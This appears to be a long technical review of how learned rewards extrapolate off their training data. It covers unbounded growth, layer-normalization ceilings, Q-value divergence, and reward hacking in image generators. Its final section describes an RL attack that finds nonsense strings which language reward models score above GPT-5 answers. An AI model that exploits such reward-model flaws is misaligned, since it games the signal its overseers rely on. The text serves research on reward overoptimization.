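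Smooth units such as GELU don't prevent unlimited growth. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 units to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and flattens in the other, but the trained GELU network had 34 units that grew to the right and 30 that grew to the left, so it grew on both sides. Its predictions were still increasing linearly at x = 200 and x = −200, where they were about 1,100 and 1,180, far below the true value of 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks with different widths and random starts, 14 grew on both sides.

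A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1, did level off. Its two ends flattened at about 20 and 23, although the highest value in the training range was 9. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved that any single-input network of sigmoid units, or the similar tanh units, approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input goes to infinity. The theorem doesn't require the constant to be near the training values. In the experiment, both ends leveled off at more than twice the highest training value, so a search for high values would favor them over the training range.

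### What one layer normalization guarantees

Layer normalization takes the values at some point inside a network, subtracts their average, and divides by their standard deviation. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become approximately (−1.22, 0, 1.22). *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that after this step, a vector of d values always has length √d. Making every value ten times larger therefore has no effect on the rest of the network.

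*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves two results about infinitely wide networks that gradient descent has trained to convergence on squared error. Both concern the expected output, which is the average over random starting weights. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. With at least one layer normalization anywhere in a fully connected network, the expected output stays within a fixed bound for every input, whatever the training set. The result also covers GELU and almost all other popular units.

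The proof uses the same theory that Xu and colleagues used. In an infinitely wide network, the expected prediction for a new input is a weighted sum over the training examples. Each example counts in proportion to its similarity to the new input, measured by how strongly a training step on one would change the output for the other. In a ReLU network without normalization, this similarity can keep growing as the new input gets larger. A single layer normalization keeps the similarity bounded, so the prediction is bounded too.

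The bound is higher for larger training sets and larger labels. It is also higher when some training examples are hard to tell apart, because the weights in the sum can then be very large. Ziomek and colleagues derived it for the worst case and note that it may be far from tight on average. The bound could therefore be much higher than any reward in the data.

Ziomek and colleagues tested the theory by training small networks, with two hidden layers of 128 units, on one-dimensional data from a sine curve, a straight line and a quadratic. Networks without layer normalization continued the trend from the edge of the data. The predictions of networks with it soon leveled off, and placing the normalization before the first hidden layer, the last or both made little difference. Leveling off was wrong for the straight line, and they stress that bounded predictions aren't necessarily correct.

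Leveling off helped on a task with real data. The researchers trained networks on proteins with a small surface area to predict a measure of structural difference, then tested them on larger proteins. On the larger proteins, networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variation in the labels, compared with 31% for those without it. On small proteins, the two were almost equal, at about 60% and 58%. Much of the gap on larger proteins arose because the networks without normalization made extreme predictions more often.

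The guarantee depends on how the network was trained as well as on its architecture. In Proposition 3.4, Ziomek and colleagues construct a network that contains layer normalization but almost entirely avoids its effect. An extra layer just before the normalization places a huge positive constant and a huge negative one next to the ordinary values. These constants determine nearly all of the standard deviation, so the normalization divides every input's values by almost the same number. The next layer multiplies the ordinary values by that number, which restores them.

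If the constants contribute 1,000 to the standard deviation, for example, then raising the typical size of the ordinary values from 1 to 100 changes the divisor by only 0.5%. The normalization has little effect until the ordinary values approach 1,000. Each such network still has an upper limit, but the constants can be arbitrarily large, so no single limit covers every network that fits the training data. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such an arrangement, and the theorem rules it out as the average outcome for very wide networks. A designer who knows only that a network contains layer normalization can't tell how high its scores can go.

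### Drift toward a constant

The results so far mostly concern inputs much larger than the training data. Inputs can also be strange without being large, such as a sketch given to a network trained on photographs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern for these in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and measured the unfamiliarity of each set of test inputs by how easily a simple classifier could tell it from the training inputs. As the inputs became less familiar, the networks' predictions moved toward a constant.

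The constant was usually close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a network trained on squared error, this is the average training label. Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming values by a matrix of weights, and after training this matrix responds strongly in only a few directions. Familiar inputs produce values that lie mostly along those directions, but unfamiliar inputs don't, so their signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The bias terms, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, then determine most of the output, and their combined effect is close to that best guess.

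In one experiment, the learned reward was a network that took a photograph from one of ten classes and predicted the reward for each possible action. The correct label earned 1, a wrong label earned −4, and declining to answer earned 0. Without information from the photograph, the expected reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so declining is the best choice. As the researchers added noise to the photographs, the predicted rewards moved toward −3.5 for naming a class and 0 for declining, and the system declined more often. This drift toward the average made the learned reward safer on unfamiliar inputs, although the system was choosing among only eleven actions.

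Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered images of digits with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the classifier's outputs moved away from the constant, even though the altered images were less like the training data than the originals. The signal inside the network also grew where it would normally shrink. They suggest that the attack adjusts an image until the values it produces inside the network line up with the weights.

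Another exception, which involved no attack, was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions drifted toward the constant when the photographs were blurred, but when the researchers added speckled noise instead, the predictions moved away from the constant and the estimated ages rose. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, and that more noise looked like more wrinkles. If so, the network was continuing a learned trend, as in the extrapolation account. A search for the photograph with the highest predicted age could exploit the same trend.

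These exceptions matter more for optimization than for ordinary use, because a search would favor any unfamiliar inputs that keep a high score.

### When scores grow and when they settle

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two patterns by arguing that they occur in different settings. They expect unlimited growth in networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalization, especially when the input has few dimensions. They expect convergence when something restricts the output or the internal values. For example, softmax probabilities can't exceed 1, and normalization keeps internal values at a standard size. In high dimensions, an unfamiliar input may also activate so little of the network that the output depends mainly on the bias terms.

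Softmax and normalization can't fully explain what Kang and colleagues found. Some of their networks were trained with squared error to predict ordinary numbers, and the internal signal also shrank in networks without any normalization. Input size is probably part of the explanation. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so a large enough input can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Hein and colleagues enlarged their noise images this way, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly kept their inputs within the usual range and assumed a maximum input length in their theoretical analysis. A score can therefore level off as inputs become less like the training data, but still grow as inputs become larger.

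Rocha and colleagues point out that convergence is also a failure to predict the truth. They consider it more dangerous than growth in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible average value than an absurdly high one. That is a fair concern when someone relies on individual predictions. But growth is the greater danger for optimization, because a search for the highest score won't select an input with an average score.

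A language reward model combines features of both settings. Its score is an unrestricted number, but the model has normalization and many internal dimensions. Its input also can't be scaled up like pixel values, since each token comes from a fixed vocabulary. There are finitely many texts up to a given maximum length, so one of them must have the highest score, even if the score would grow without limit on arbitrary numerical inputs. The important question is how high that score can be.

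### The ceiling on a normalized reward

*reward-lens* is a software library for examining the inner workings of reward models. In the models that Nadaf (2026) analyzed with it, the network represents a whole answer as a list of d values, h, taken at the answer's last token after a final normalization. The score is a weighted sum of these values plus a constant b:

r = w·h + b

The sum w·h equals the length of w, times the length of h, times the cosine of the angle between them. Normalization fixes the length of h at √d, and a cosine can't exceed 1, so

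r ≤ √d × ‖w‖ + b

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The score reaches this ceiling only if h points in exactly the same direction as w.

A normalization layer usually also multiplies each value by a learned number, called a gain, and may add a learned constant. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) shows that the gains stretch the set of possible outputs from a sphere into an ellipsoid. The ceiling remains, but each weight in the formula must be multiplied by its gain, and the added constants shift the result. Subtracting the average can lower the ceiling slightly. As *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains, this step removes the part of h that is equal in every coordinate, so the part of w that is equal in every coordinate has no effect. RMSNorm, a variant common in language models, omits the subtraction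 but still rescales the values.

The ceiling is useful in robot control, where learned estimates of an action's long-term value can otherwise diverge. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) derived this ceiling for a network that computes its estimate from a normalized layer. They also trained small networks on points within a circle of radius 0.5, labeling each point with its distance from the center. Outside the circle, the predictions of an ordinary ReLU network kept rising, while those of a network with layer normalization stayed bounded.

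Ball and colleagues give the ceiling as ‖w‖ alone, which is correct if normalization gives the layer's values a length of at most 1. With the standard length of √d, the ceiling is √d times as high, or 16 times as high for a layer with 256 values. *WOMBET* (2026), a later method for robot learning, uses the product of ‖w‖ and the length of the layer's values, which is correct in both cases. The ceiling doesn't support Ball and colleagues' conclusion that values for unfamiliar actions are unlikely to be much greater than those in the data, though that may often be true in practice.

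This is because ordinary inputs don't come close to the ceiling. In one of the reward models Nadaf examined, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, h has 4,096 values, so √d is 64. If h pointed in a random direction, the cosine would have a standard deviation of about 1/64, and w·h would have a standard deviation of about ‖w‖. The ceiling would then be 64 standard deviations above the average. Training makes h vary along w more than chance would, so the real figure is probably below 64.

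Nadaf found that the preferred answer outscored the rejected one by an average of 4.5 to 9.4 points in this model, depending on the type of comparison. For helpfulness, the average gap was 6.4 points, which corresponds to a 99.8% probability of preference on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a gap of 6.4 points reflects a cosine difference of 0.1, then √d × ‖w‖ is 64, and an answer at the ceiling would score ten typical gaps above one with a cosine of zero. If the same gap reflected a cosine difference of only 0.02, the answer at the ceiling would score fifty typical gaps higher.

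The ceiling is meaningful only in comparison with gaps like these. In ArmoRM, another reward model in Nadaf's tests, the average gaps were between 0.02 and 0.10, so a ceiling of 5 would be far above ordinary scores. In Skywork it would be less than one typical gap. The ceiling may also be unreachable, because the earlier layers might never produce values that point along w. The highest score any text can get therefore lies somewhere between the best score a search has found and the ceiling given by the formula.

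Leveling off also doesn't necessarily move the optimum back toward the data. Suppose that the learned reward in the earlier example curves as it rises, so that at a distance u beyond x = 4 it is

2.4 + 0.2u / (1 + u/c)

The slope at the edge of the data is still 0.2, but the score now levels off at 2.4 + 0.2c. If c is 10, it levels off at 4.4, so the spike at 5.1 has the highest score however far the search goes. If c is 50, it levels off at 12.4, and inputs beyond about x = 22.5 score higher than the spike. Without the spike, the furthest input would score highest in both cases, because the curve never stops rising. With c at 10, a search up to x = 100 would then find an unremarkable learned reward of 4.2 at an input whose true reward is −900.

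## Robot actions and images pushed to a maximum

A robot's motor accepts only a certain range of commands, and a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white. A learned score that keeps rising with distance from the training data therefore reaches its maximum at the border of the allowed range. In robot control, the highest-scoring actions tend to lie at that border, and a feedback loop during training can make their estimated values grow without limit. Searches for high-scoring images also end far from real photographs, but specific patterns explain more of the high scores than distance does.

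### Learning action values from recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed set of recordings, with no further trials. Each recording contains a state s, the action a that the robot took, the reward r it received and the next state s′. A network Q(s, a) learns to estimate the action's long-run value, the total reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less. The controller tends to choose actions with high estimates, so Q serves as the learned reward, even though the recorded rewards are correct.

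The recordings don't contain long-run values. A common method, Q-learning, builds its training target partly from the network's own estimates:

target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all allowed actions a′)

The training target uses the highest estimated value among all allowed actions, including actions the robot never took in that state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that this maximum tends to select an action whose value the network overestimates, and that the target then passes the error back to earlier states. A robot that could still experiment would try the action and correct the estimate when the result was worse than predicted, but a fixed dataset doesn't allow this.

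### Estimates that chase themselves upward

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, explain how these errors can grow without limit:

1. The actions with the highest estimates move to the border of the allowed range. In simulated robots whose estimates were diverging, these actions had almost the greatest possible length, while the recorded actions were much shorter.
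2. A training step raises the estimate for a recorded action toward its target. The same weights also determine the estimates at the border, so those rise too, and they can rise by more.
3. The target depends on the estimate at the border, so the target rises as well. If it rises by more than the recorded action's estimate did, the gap between them is now wider.
4. The next step tries to close the wider gap and raises the border estimate again.

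Yue and colleagues call this loop self-excitation. It starts from the linear behavior of ReLU networks far from the data. When a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, making an input ten times larger also makes any change in the weights affect its score ten times as much. They proved that in a two-layer ReLU network, the influence of a training step at an input x on the score at λx grows in proportion to λ.

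They illustrated this with a network that has two inputs and 10,000 hidden units. They calculated its neural tangent kernel, the measure of similarity between inputs that Ziomek and colleagues' bound for layer normalization is based on. A small increase in the score at (0.1, 0.2) produced an increase about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4).

In Q-learning, such a ratio can widen the gap between an estimate and its target. Suppose that γ is 0.99, that the target starts 1 point above the recorded action's estimate, and that each training step raises that estimate by a tenth of the gap. In the first step, the recorded action's estimate rises by 0.1, the border estimate by 0.45, and the target by 0.4455. The gap is then about 1.35, and after ten steps it is about 19. If the border estimate rose by only half a point for each point gained by the recorded action, the gap would shrink by about 5% per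 step. In this one-example case, the gap grows whenever γ times the ratio exceeds 1.

The ratio of 4.5 shouldn't be carried over to robots. The point (4, 4) is about 25 times as far from the origin as (0.1, 0.2), whereas a robot's border actions are usually less than twice as long as its recorded ones. For robot tasks, Yue and colleagues calculated the effect across the whole dataset. They used the matrix

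A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

where X contains the recorded states and actions, X* contains the next states paired with the actions that currently score highest, and G contains the kernel values between them. The gaps between estimates and targets grow if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. When the researchers varied γ, the estimates passed one million in the runs where the largest eigenvalue was positive. Within a single run, the eigenvalue and the estimates surged together.

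The theory assumes that the highest-scoring actions eventually stop changing and that the kernel keeps the same pattern as it grows. Both happened in the simulated robot tasks, but the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They had removed two common safeguards: a slowly updated copy of the network for computing targets, and a rule that keeps the controller close to the recorded behavior. These runs are therefore better evidence of how divergence works than of how often it would happen in ordinary practice.

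The most precise test used a much simpler task, in which an agent moved around a plane by choosing among eight moves. Every reward was zero, so the correct estimate was zero everywhere, and any growth came entirely from the network's own estimates. For a two-layer network with plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the reciprocal of the error falls in a straight line, so the error becomes infinite when the line reaches zero. Yue and colleagues fitted the line to steps 450 to 500 and predicted a collapse at step 605, which is when the network's values became invalid. However, the task had no continuous range of actions, so it tested the feedback loop but not the move to the border.

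With Adam, a more common training method, the estimates grow more slowly. The theory predicts that a three-layer network's estimates grow with the cube of the number of training steps, and the estimates in the robot tasks grew at that rate.

### The maximum without the feedback loop

In Q-learning, selecting an action puts its score into the training targets, and training on those targets raises the score further. This self-excitation doesn't occur when searching a fixed learned reward. The highest-scoring input may be badly overrated, but searching for it doesn't change its score.

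*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) separates the two effects. Its researchers trained Q with targets that used only the next recorded action, so training never took a maximum over actions. They then searched the trained network for the highest-scoring actions. The table gives the average action length as a fraction of the greatest length allowed.

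| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-scoring actions | Highest-scoring actions, with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Walking robot in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Walking robot in a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The search therefore ends near the border even without the feedback loop. If each command must lie between −1 and 1, the allowed actions form a box, and only actions at its corners have the greatest length. A fraction of 0.95 or more of that length means most commands are close to their limits at the same time. A random point in the box has a fraction between 0.5 and 0.6 on average.

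These actions are as far out as the limits permit, although in the pen task they are only about 18% longer than the recorded ones. Their position suggests that the score keeps rising in some direction, which would put the best actions in a corner of the box. Narrow local flaws should instead scatter them throughout it. The lengths alone don't show that the score rises steadily all the way, but another experiment in the same work supports a trend. The researchers trained the network to give very low values to impossible actions, at 100 to 1,000 times the allowed limits. This improved a controller that uses estimates for unrecorded actions, but hardly changed the results of a method that learns only from recorded ones. Such a distant correction can reverse a trend that extends beyond the box, but it should have little effect on a narrow spike inside it.

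### What layer normalization changes

The table shows that layer normalization barely moves the highest-scoring actions. It weakens the feedback loop instead. Yue and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network with layer normalization, a training step on one input has a bounded influence on every other input, however distant. In their two-input illustration, the influence peaked at the training point and decreased with distance.

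Layer normalization helped most when data was scarce and made little difference with the full data. The researchers kept a random 1% of the recordings for nine simulated walking and running tasks and tested several existing methods. All the methods had safeguards against overestimation, but their estimates still diverged, and they scored only about 50 to 150 points in total over the nine tasks. With the full data, leading methods average more than 90 points per task. Adding layer normalization raised the total from 50 to 300 for CQL, which deliberately lowers the estimates of unrecorded actions, and from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, which penalizes departures from the recorded actions.

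A maze task shows why keeping the controller close to the recordings isn't always enough. The recordings contained many poor attempts. With a weak constraint, the controller did fairly well at first, then the estimates diverged and its score fell to zero. With a strong constraint, it copied the poor attempts and never got through the maze. Layer normalization made the weak constraint workable, raising the average score over six mazes from 29.6 to 73.1. Training more often on successful attempts raised it further, to 80.8.

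A bounded score doesn't guarantee a good controller. In one large maze, the controller scored 0 with only the first of three hidden layers normalized and 72.7 with all three normalized. In another maze of the same size, it scored more than 60 either way. The robot's performance still depends on how bad the best-scoring action is and how strongly something else constrains the controller.

### Images that maximize a classifier's score

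The allowed images also form a box. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, each between 0 and 1, and at a corner of the box every value is either 0 or 1. Starting from uniform gray, changing every value by 0.007 moves the image a straight-line distance of 2.7, while any corner is 194 away, so the limits allow many images that look nothing like photographs. If the learned reward were a weighted sum of the brightness values, the highest-scoring image would be a corner. The small change behind an adversarial optimum moves each value in the direction that raises the reward, and enlarging it until every value reaches its limit would produce that corner image.

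Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched the space of possible images by imitating evolution. They repeatedly altered images at random and kept those that a classifier was most confident about. When they altered pixels independently, the results looked like static. Within 50 rounds, a classifier of handwritten digits was at least 99.99% confident that such images showed digits. A classifier with 1,000 classes of photograph was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence was about 22%, although it was at least 99% confident about the images for 45 classes.

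A second version of the search drew images with mathematical functions that favor symmetry and repetition. It reached a median confidence of 88% in 5,000 rounds. People still couldn't recognize most of these images, but many contained a hint of the intended object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.

Both kinds of image are far from the training photographs. The static images are distant adversarial optima, since most static doesn't receive such high confidence. The regular images seem to combine a specific pattern with a trend. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated element, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly, so adding copies had raised the score. Their explanation resembles the extrapolation account. A classifier has to divide the whole input space among its labels, so a label's region can extend far beyond the examples, and an image deep inside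 that region can get a high score. They didn't trace the score along a path from real photographs, which would have been a more direct test.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got a similar result in *Feature Visualization* when they used gradient ascent to adjust images to activate chosen parts of a classifier as strongly as possible. Without further restrictions, this produced noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns. They suspected that this happened partly because networks skip over pixels as they shrink an image internally, which makes some pixels matter more than their neighbors.

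Researchers had to restrict the search to get recognizable pictures. One restriction penalized differences between neighboring pixels. Another shifted, rotated or resized the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. The second restriction works because the unrestricted optimum depends on a precise arrangement of pixels, which suggests a specific pattern far from the data rather than a broad trend. The image that an ordinary classifier scores as most like a cat therefore doesn't look like a cat. The need to restrict the search also matters in the dispute over computer-generated faces.

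### Searching a classifier that resists small changes

The outcome is different if the classifier has been trained to resist small changes to images. Each step of this adversarial training searches for the small change to an image that most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the changed image. This targets the classifier's flaws on images close to the training data.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took a classifier trained this way and used gradient ascent to raise its score for a chosen class. Each search started from a blurry random image with roughly the colors and shapes of that class, and could move the image many times further than the changes used in training. The search produced recognizable animals and objects without a separate image generator or the restrictions used in feature visualization.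 The same classifier could also fill in missing parts of a photograph or turn a rough sketch into a more realistic picture.

The result suggests that repairing local flaws also changes what a long search finds. In an ordinary classifier, each step of gradient ascent looks like noise, so the steps add up to more noise. After adversarial training, each step tends to add features people recognize, such as fur or a beak, and the steps add up to an object. This continues at distances that training never covered, so the repair generalizes beyond the data. This fits Salvatore and colleagues' finding that more robust networks have confident regions further from random noise.

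Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and a classifier can guide each step toward a chosen label. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) reports that earlier studies found that guidance from ordinary classifiers makes the images worse and that adversarial training reduces the problem.

These results don't show that a robust classifier's highest-scoring image is realistic. Santurkar and colleagues started the search from plausible colors and shapes and limited how far it could go. The highest-scoring image within that limit is still far from any particular photograph, but it now scores highly because of a trend that people largely agree with, that an image with more of an animal's visible features shows more of that animal. Exaggerating this trend far enough could still produce an unrealistic image.

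### Sharp peaks in image rewards

Image generators start with an advantage over pixel-by-pixel searches because most of their outputs are already realistic. Developers often train them further to raise a learned reward for human preference. When this training overoptimizes the reward, researchers often call it reward hacking.

Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack. They measured the sharpness of the learned reward r around a generated image x as

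r(x) − (the lowest r within a small distance ρ of x)

High sharpness means that a slight change to the image can remove much of its reward. While Stable Diffusion 1.5 was being trained on one reward model, higher sharpness went with lower scores from two other reward models, which stood in for human judgment. The correlations were −0.80 and −0.67.

These correlations come from measurements taken during training, so both quantities could have changed for some other reason. Sharpness is also better evidence of what causes a high reward than of how far the image is from real photographs. A reward that disappears after a slight change probably depends on a specific pattern, but the image could have moved far from real photographs before the generator found that pattern.

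Kim and Sim then trained generators on the lowest reward near each image instead of the reward at the image. With one training method, this raised the second reward model's score from 20.21 to 21.53 and the third's from 0.03 to 0.53. But the score from the reward model used in training also rose, from 24.93 to 32.02. If the change had only stopped the generator from exploiting false peaks, that score would more likely have fallen. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more effective training in general.

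*Explore or Converge?* (2026) instead attributes reward hacking mainly to applying the same reward at every stage of a diffusion model's image generation, although early stages set the layout and later ones the detail. It lists repeated structures, exaggerated local patterns and a loss of variety as typical signs. The repetition and exaggeration would fit a continued trend, like the extra copies in the images of Nguyen and colleagues, but they don't show how the reward changes between an ordinary image and an exaggerated one.

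### Drift away from realistic images

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, propose that further training on preferences pushes a generator's images off the set of realistic ones, an effect they call manifold drift. Realistic images are a tiny part of all possible images, and researchers often picture them as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in a space with many more dimensions. A flow-matching generator starts from random noise and follows a learned velocity at each moment until it arrives at an image. Han and colleagues proved that, before this further training, an ideally trained generator of this kind ends exactly on the surface.

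The movement of an output in a single small training step can be split into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. Their main theorem is that if the perpendicular part isn't zero to a first approximation, every sufficiently small step takes the output off the surface. The proof uses the fact that this perpendicular part shrinks in proportion to the step, whereas a point that stays on a smooth surface departs from the flat tangent plane only in proportion to the square of the distance it moves. On a circle of radius 1, for example, moving 0.01 along the curve takes a point 0.00005 away from the tangent line. If a tenth of the movement is perpendicular, the departure is 0.001, which is twenty times too large for the point to be on the circle.

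The theorem gives a sufficient condition and applies to any training objective. It doesn't establish that preference training always meets that condition or how far the output moves. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any imperfect update will have some perpendicular part. A tiny departure may be invisible, so it matters whether the departures add up.

Han and colleagues measured this in three dimensions, using a surface with two bumps and a dip between them. In every training pair, the preferred point was on a bump and the rejected point was in the dip. They trained a generator with FlowDPO, which learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A setting called β controls how soon training stops pushing the preferred and rejected examples apart. They counted a point as preferred if its horizontal position was within either bump's strip, whatever its height,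 and as on the surface if its height was within 0.15 of the correct value.

| Training method | In the preferred region | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, β = 1 | 92.0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, β = 10 | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| FlowDPO, β = 100 | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with a penalty for leaving the original generator | 51.7% | 87.4% |
| FlowDPO, β = 1, with extra training on preferred examples | 91.7% | 88.5% |
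| Training on preferred examples only | 93.6% | 88.3% |

At β = 1, nearly all the points satisfied the preference, but none were on the surface. Training on preferred examples alone did slightly better on the preference and kept most points on the surface, so points didn't have to leave the surface to satisfy the preference. The penalty for moving away from the original generator also kept most points on the surface, but it removed much of the gain in preference.

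The FlowDPO formula helps explain the drift. Let E be the increase in the generator's squared prediction error since preference training began, calculated separately for the preferred and rejected examples. FlowDPO minimizes

−log σ(β × (E_rejected − E_preferred))

where σ is the function that the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn a difference into a probability. The generator can lower the error on preferred examples only to zero, but it can raise the error on rejected ones without limit. Han and colleagues argue that this second term pushes outputs off the surface. The push falls to about a tenth of its initial strength once β times the difference reaches 3. That happens at a difference of 3 when β is 1, and at only 0.03 when β is 100, which is consistent with the much greater drift at low β.

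The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about learned rewards. Its outputs moved away from the data, probably because a quantity in the training objective could keep improving without limit. This resembles the extrapolation account, except that no reward network had learned a trend from examples. The distance measure is also coarse, because it shows that the points were more than 0.15 from the surface but not how much more.

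For real images, Han and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on pairs that favored correctly written text. They relied on other scores and human judgments rather than measuring distance from the set of realistic images. The table compares the original generator with FlowDPO at β = 100 for two strengths of guidance, which controls how closely the generator follows the prompt.

| Generator | Guidance | Text accuracy | Match to requested objects | Predicted human preference |
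|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 5.38 |
| FlowDPO | 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 7.18 |
| Original | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 |
| FlowDPO | 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 |

With FlowDPO at a guidance of 4.5, text accuracy improved while predicted human preference and the match to requested objects fell, as one would expect from reward hacking. At 2.0, text accuracy and predicted preference both rose, and the match to requested objects fell only slightly. Han and colleagues compare both results with the original generator at 4.5, which makes the result at 2.0 look worse than it does when compared at equal guidance. They also report visibly lower image quality after FlowDPO.

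A reward for correct text doesn't penalize the generator for making the rest of the picture unrealistic. Han and colleagues expect drift to be harder to notice with a reward for overall quality, because the images may still look good after leaving the original set. They accept that leaving it can be an improvement when the original generator is weak. For the real images, the scores show that quality can decline as text accuracy rises, but not how far the images moved or whether a trend or a specific pattern was responsible.

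## Nonsense text that language reward models score highly

Reinforcement learning can find unreadable strings that a language reward model scores far above good answers, apparently because of specific patterns in the strings. Readable exploits, such as list formatting and flattery, more often continue a trend in the training data, although some short phrases get undeserved high scores from model judges for other reasons.

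### A search among nonsense texts

Zhang and colleagues attacked two open reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests how well reward models pick out good answers. A language model wrote an answer, a fixed rule replaced its tokens with others, and the reward model scored the result. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise that score.

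One rule shuffled the vocabulary at random, and the other looked up one model's token numbers in another model's vocabulary. Both turned readable sentences into nonsense. The search could have returned to readable text only by learning to reverse the rule, which was very unlikely. The researchers also left out the KL penalty, so the language model was not penalized for moving far from its starting point.

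The table gives average scores on 100 prompts, with eight strings per prompt. The percentages are the share of strings that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama reward model | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen reward model | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimized, mismatched vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
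| Optimized, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The optimized string repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. The Llama reward model gave it +43.75 and GPT-5's story +30.63. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that lead implies only about a 1 in 500,000 chance that a person would prefer GPT-5's story. Normalization caps this model's scores, but the cap is clearly well above the scores of good answers.

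### Strangeness alone does not raise the score

Random tokens score low, so reward does not generally rise with distance from ordinary text. Their scores are also very similar. Among the eight random strings for each prompt, the lowest score on the Llama model averaged −4.16 across prompts and the highest averaged −2.33. If the scores are normally distributed, this range implies a standard deviation of about 0.6, which puts the average GPT-5 answer more than 30 standard deviations above the average random string. Such uniform scores resemble the drift toward a constant that Kang and colleagues found for unfamiliar inputs.

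Before training, the sentences with shuffled vocabulary scored even lower, averaging −18.15 on the Llama model. After training, the same shuffling rule produced strings that averaged +43.78. Both sets were nonsense, so distance from ordinary text can't explain the 62-point difference.

The score could still rise steadily in some direction that random strings almost never follow. Reinforcement learning makes progress only when some attempts score better than others, so the success of the training suggests that scores can improve in stages among nonsense texts. But the training started from nonsense, so it doesn't show that scores rise steadily from ordinary answers to high-scoring nonsense.

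### The winning strings are far from ordinary text

The high-scoring nonsense strings are far from ordinary answers by edit distance, meaning and probability, so small changes to good answers can't explain them. Small changes may still cause other errors in the same reward models. The search began among nonsense, so it would probably have missed a readable answer with an inflated score.

### A sudden jump near the end

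For the attack with mismatched vocabularies on the Llama model, Zhang and colleagues also cut the winning strings short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The shortest pieces scored below zero. Longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values, averaging about +7 at 1,792 tokens, and the full 2,048-token strings averaged above +30. The last 256 tokens therefore added more than 23 points, whereas a steady rise from zero to +7 over the first 1,792 tokens would have added about 1 point per 256 tokens.

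The score doesn't grow steadily, as it would if each extra token added a little. The researchers suggest that the reward model responds to the pattern only when enough of it is present. Alternatively, the ending may matter most, since training rewarded only complete outputs and could have placed the decisive tokens near the end. Scoring the last 256 tokens on their own would help distinguish these explanations.

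Cutting a string short may also lower its score simply because a reward model trained only on complete answers may give arbitrary scores to partial ones, as *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves. The test also measures how the score grows with length rather than with distance from ordinary text, because even a short piece of the string is nonsense.

Zhang and colleagues didn't track how the score changes between ordinary text and a winning string, for example by gradually replacing the words of a good answer with tokens from the string. They also didn't measure how many tokens of a winning string one can change before its score collapses.

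Even a clear result from such tests would apply only to the text, not to the network's internal values. The final score is a weighted sum of those values, so if a string scores higher than ordinary answers, its values must lie further in the rewarded direction. A pattern that looks isolated in the text may therefore continue a trend inside the reward model.

### Searches that end in recognizable language

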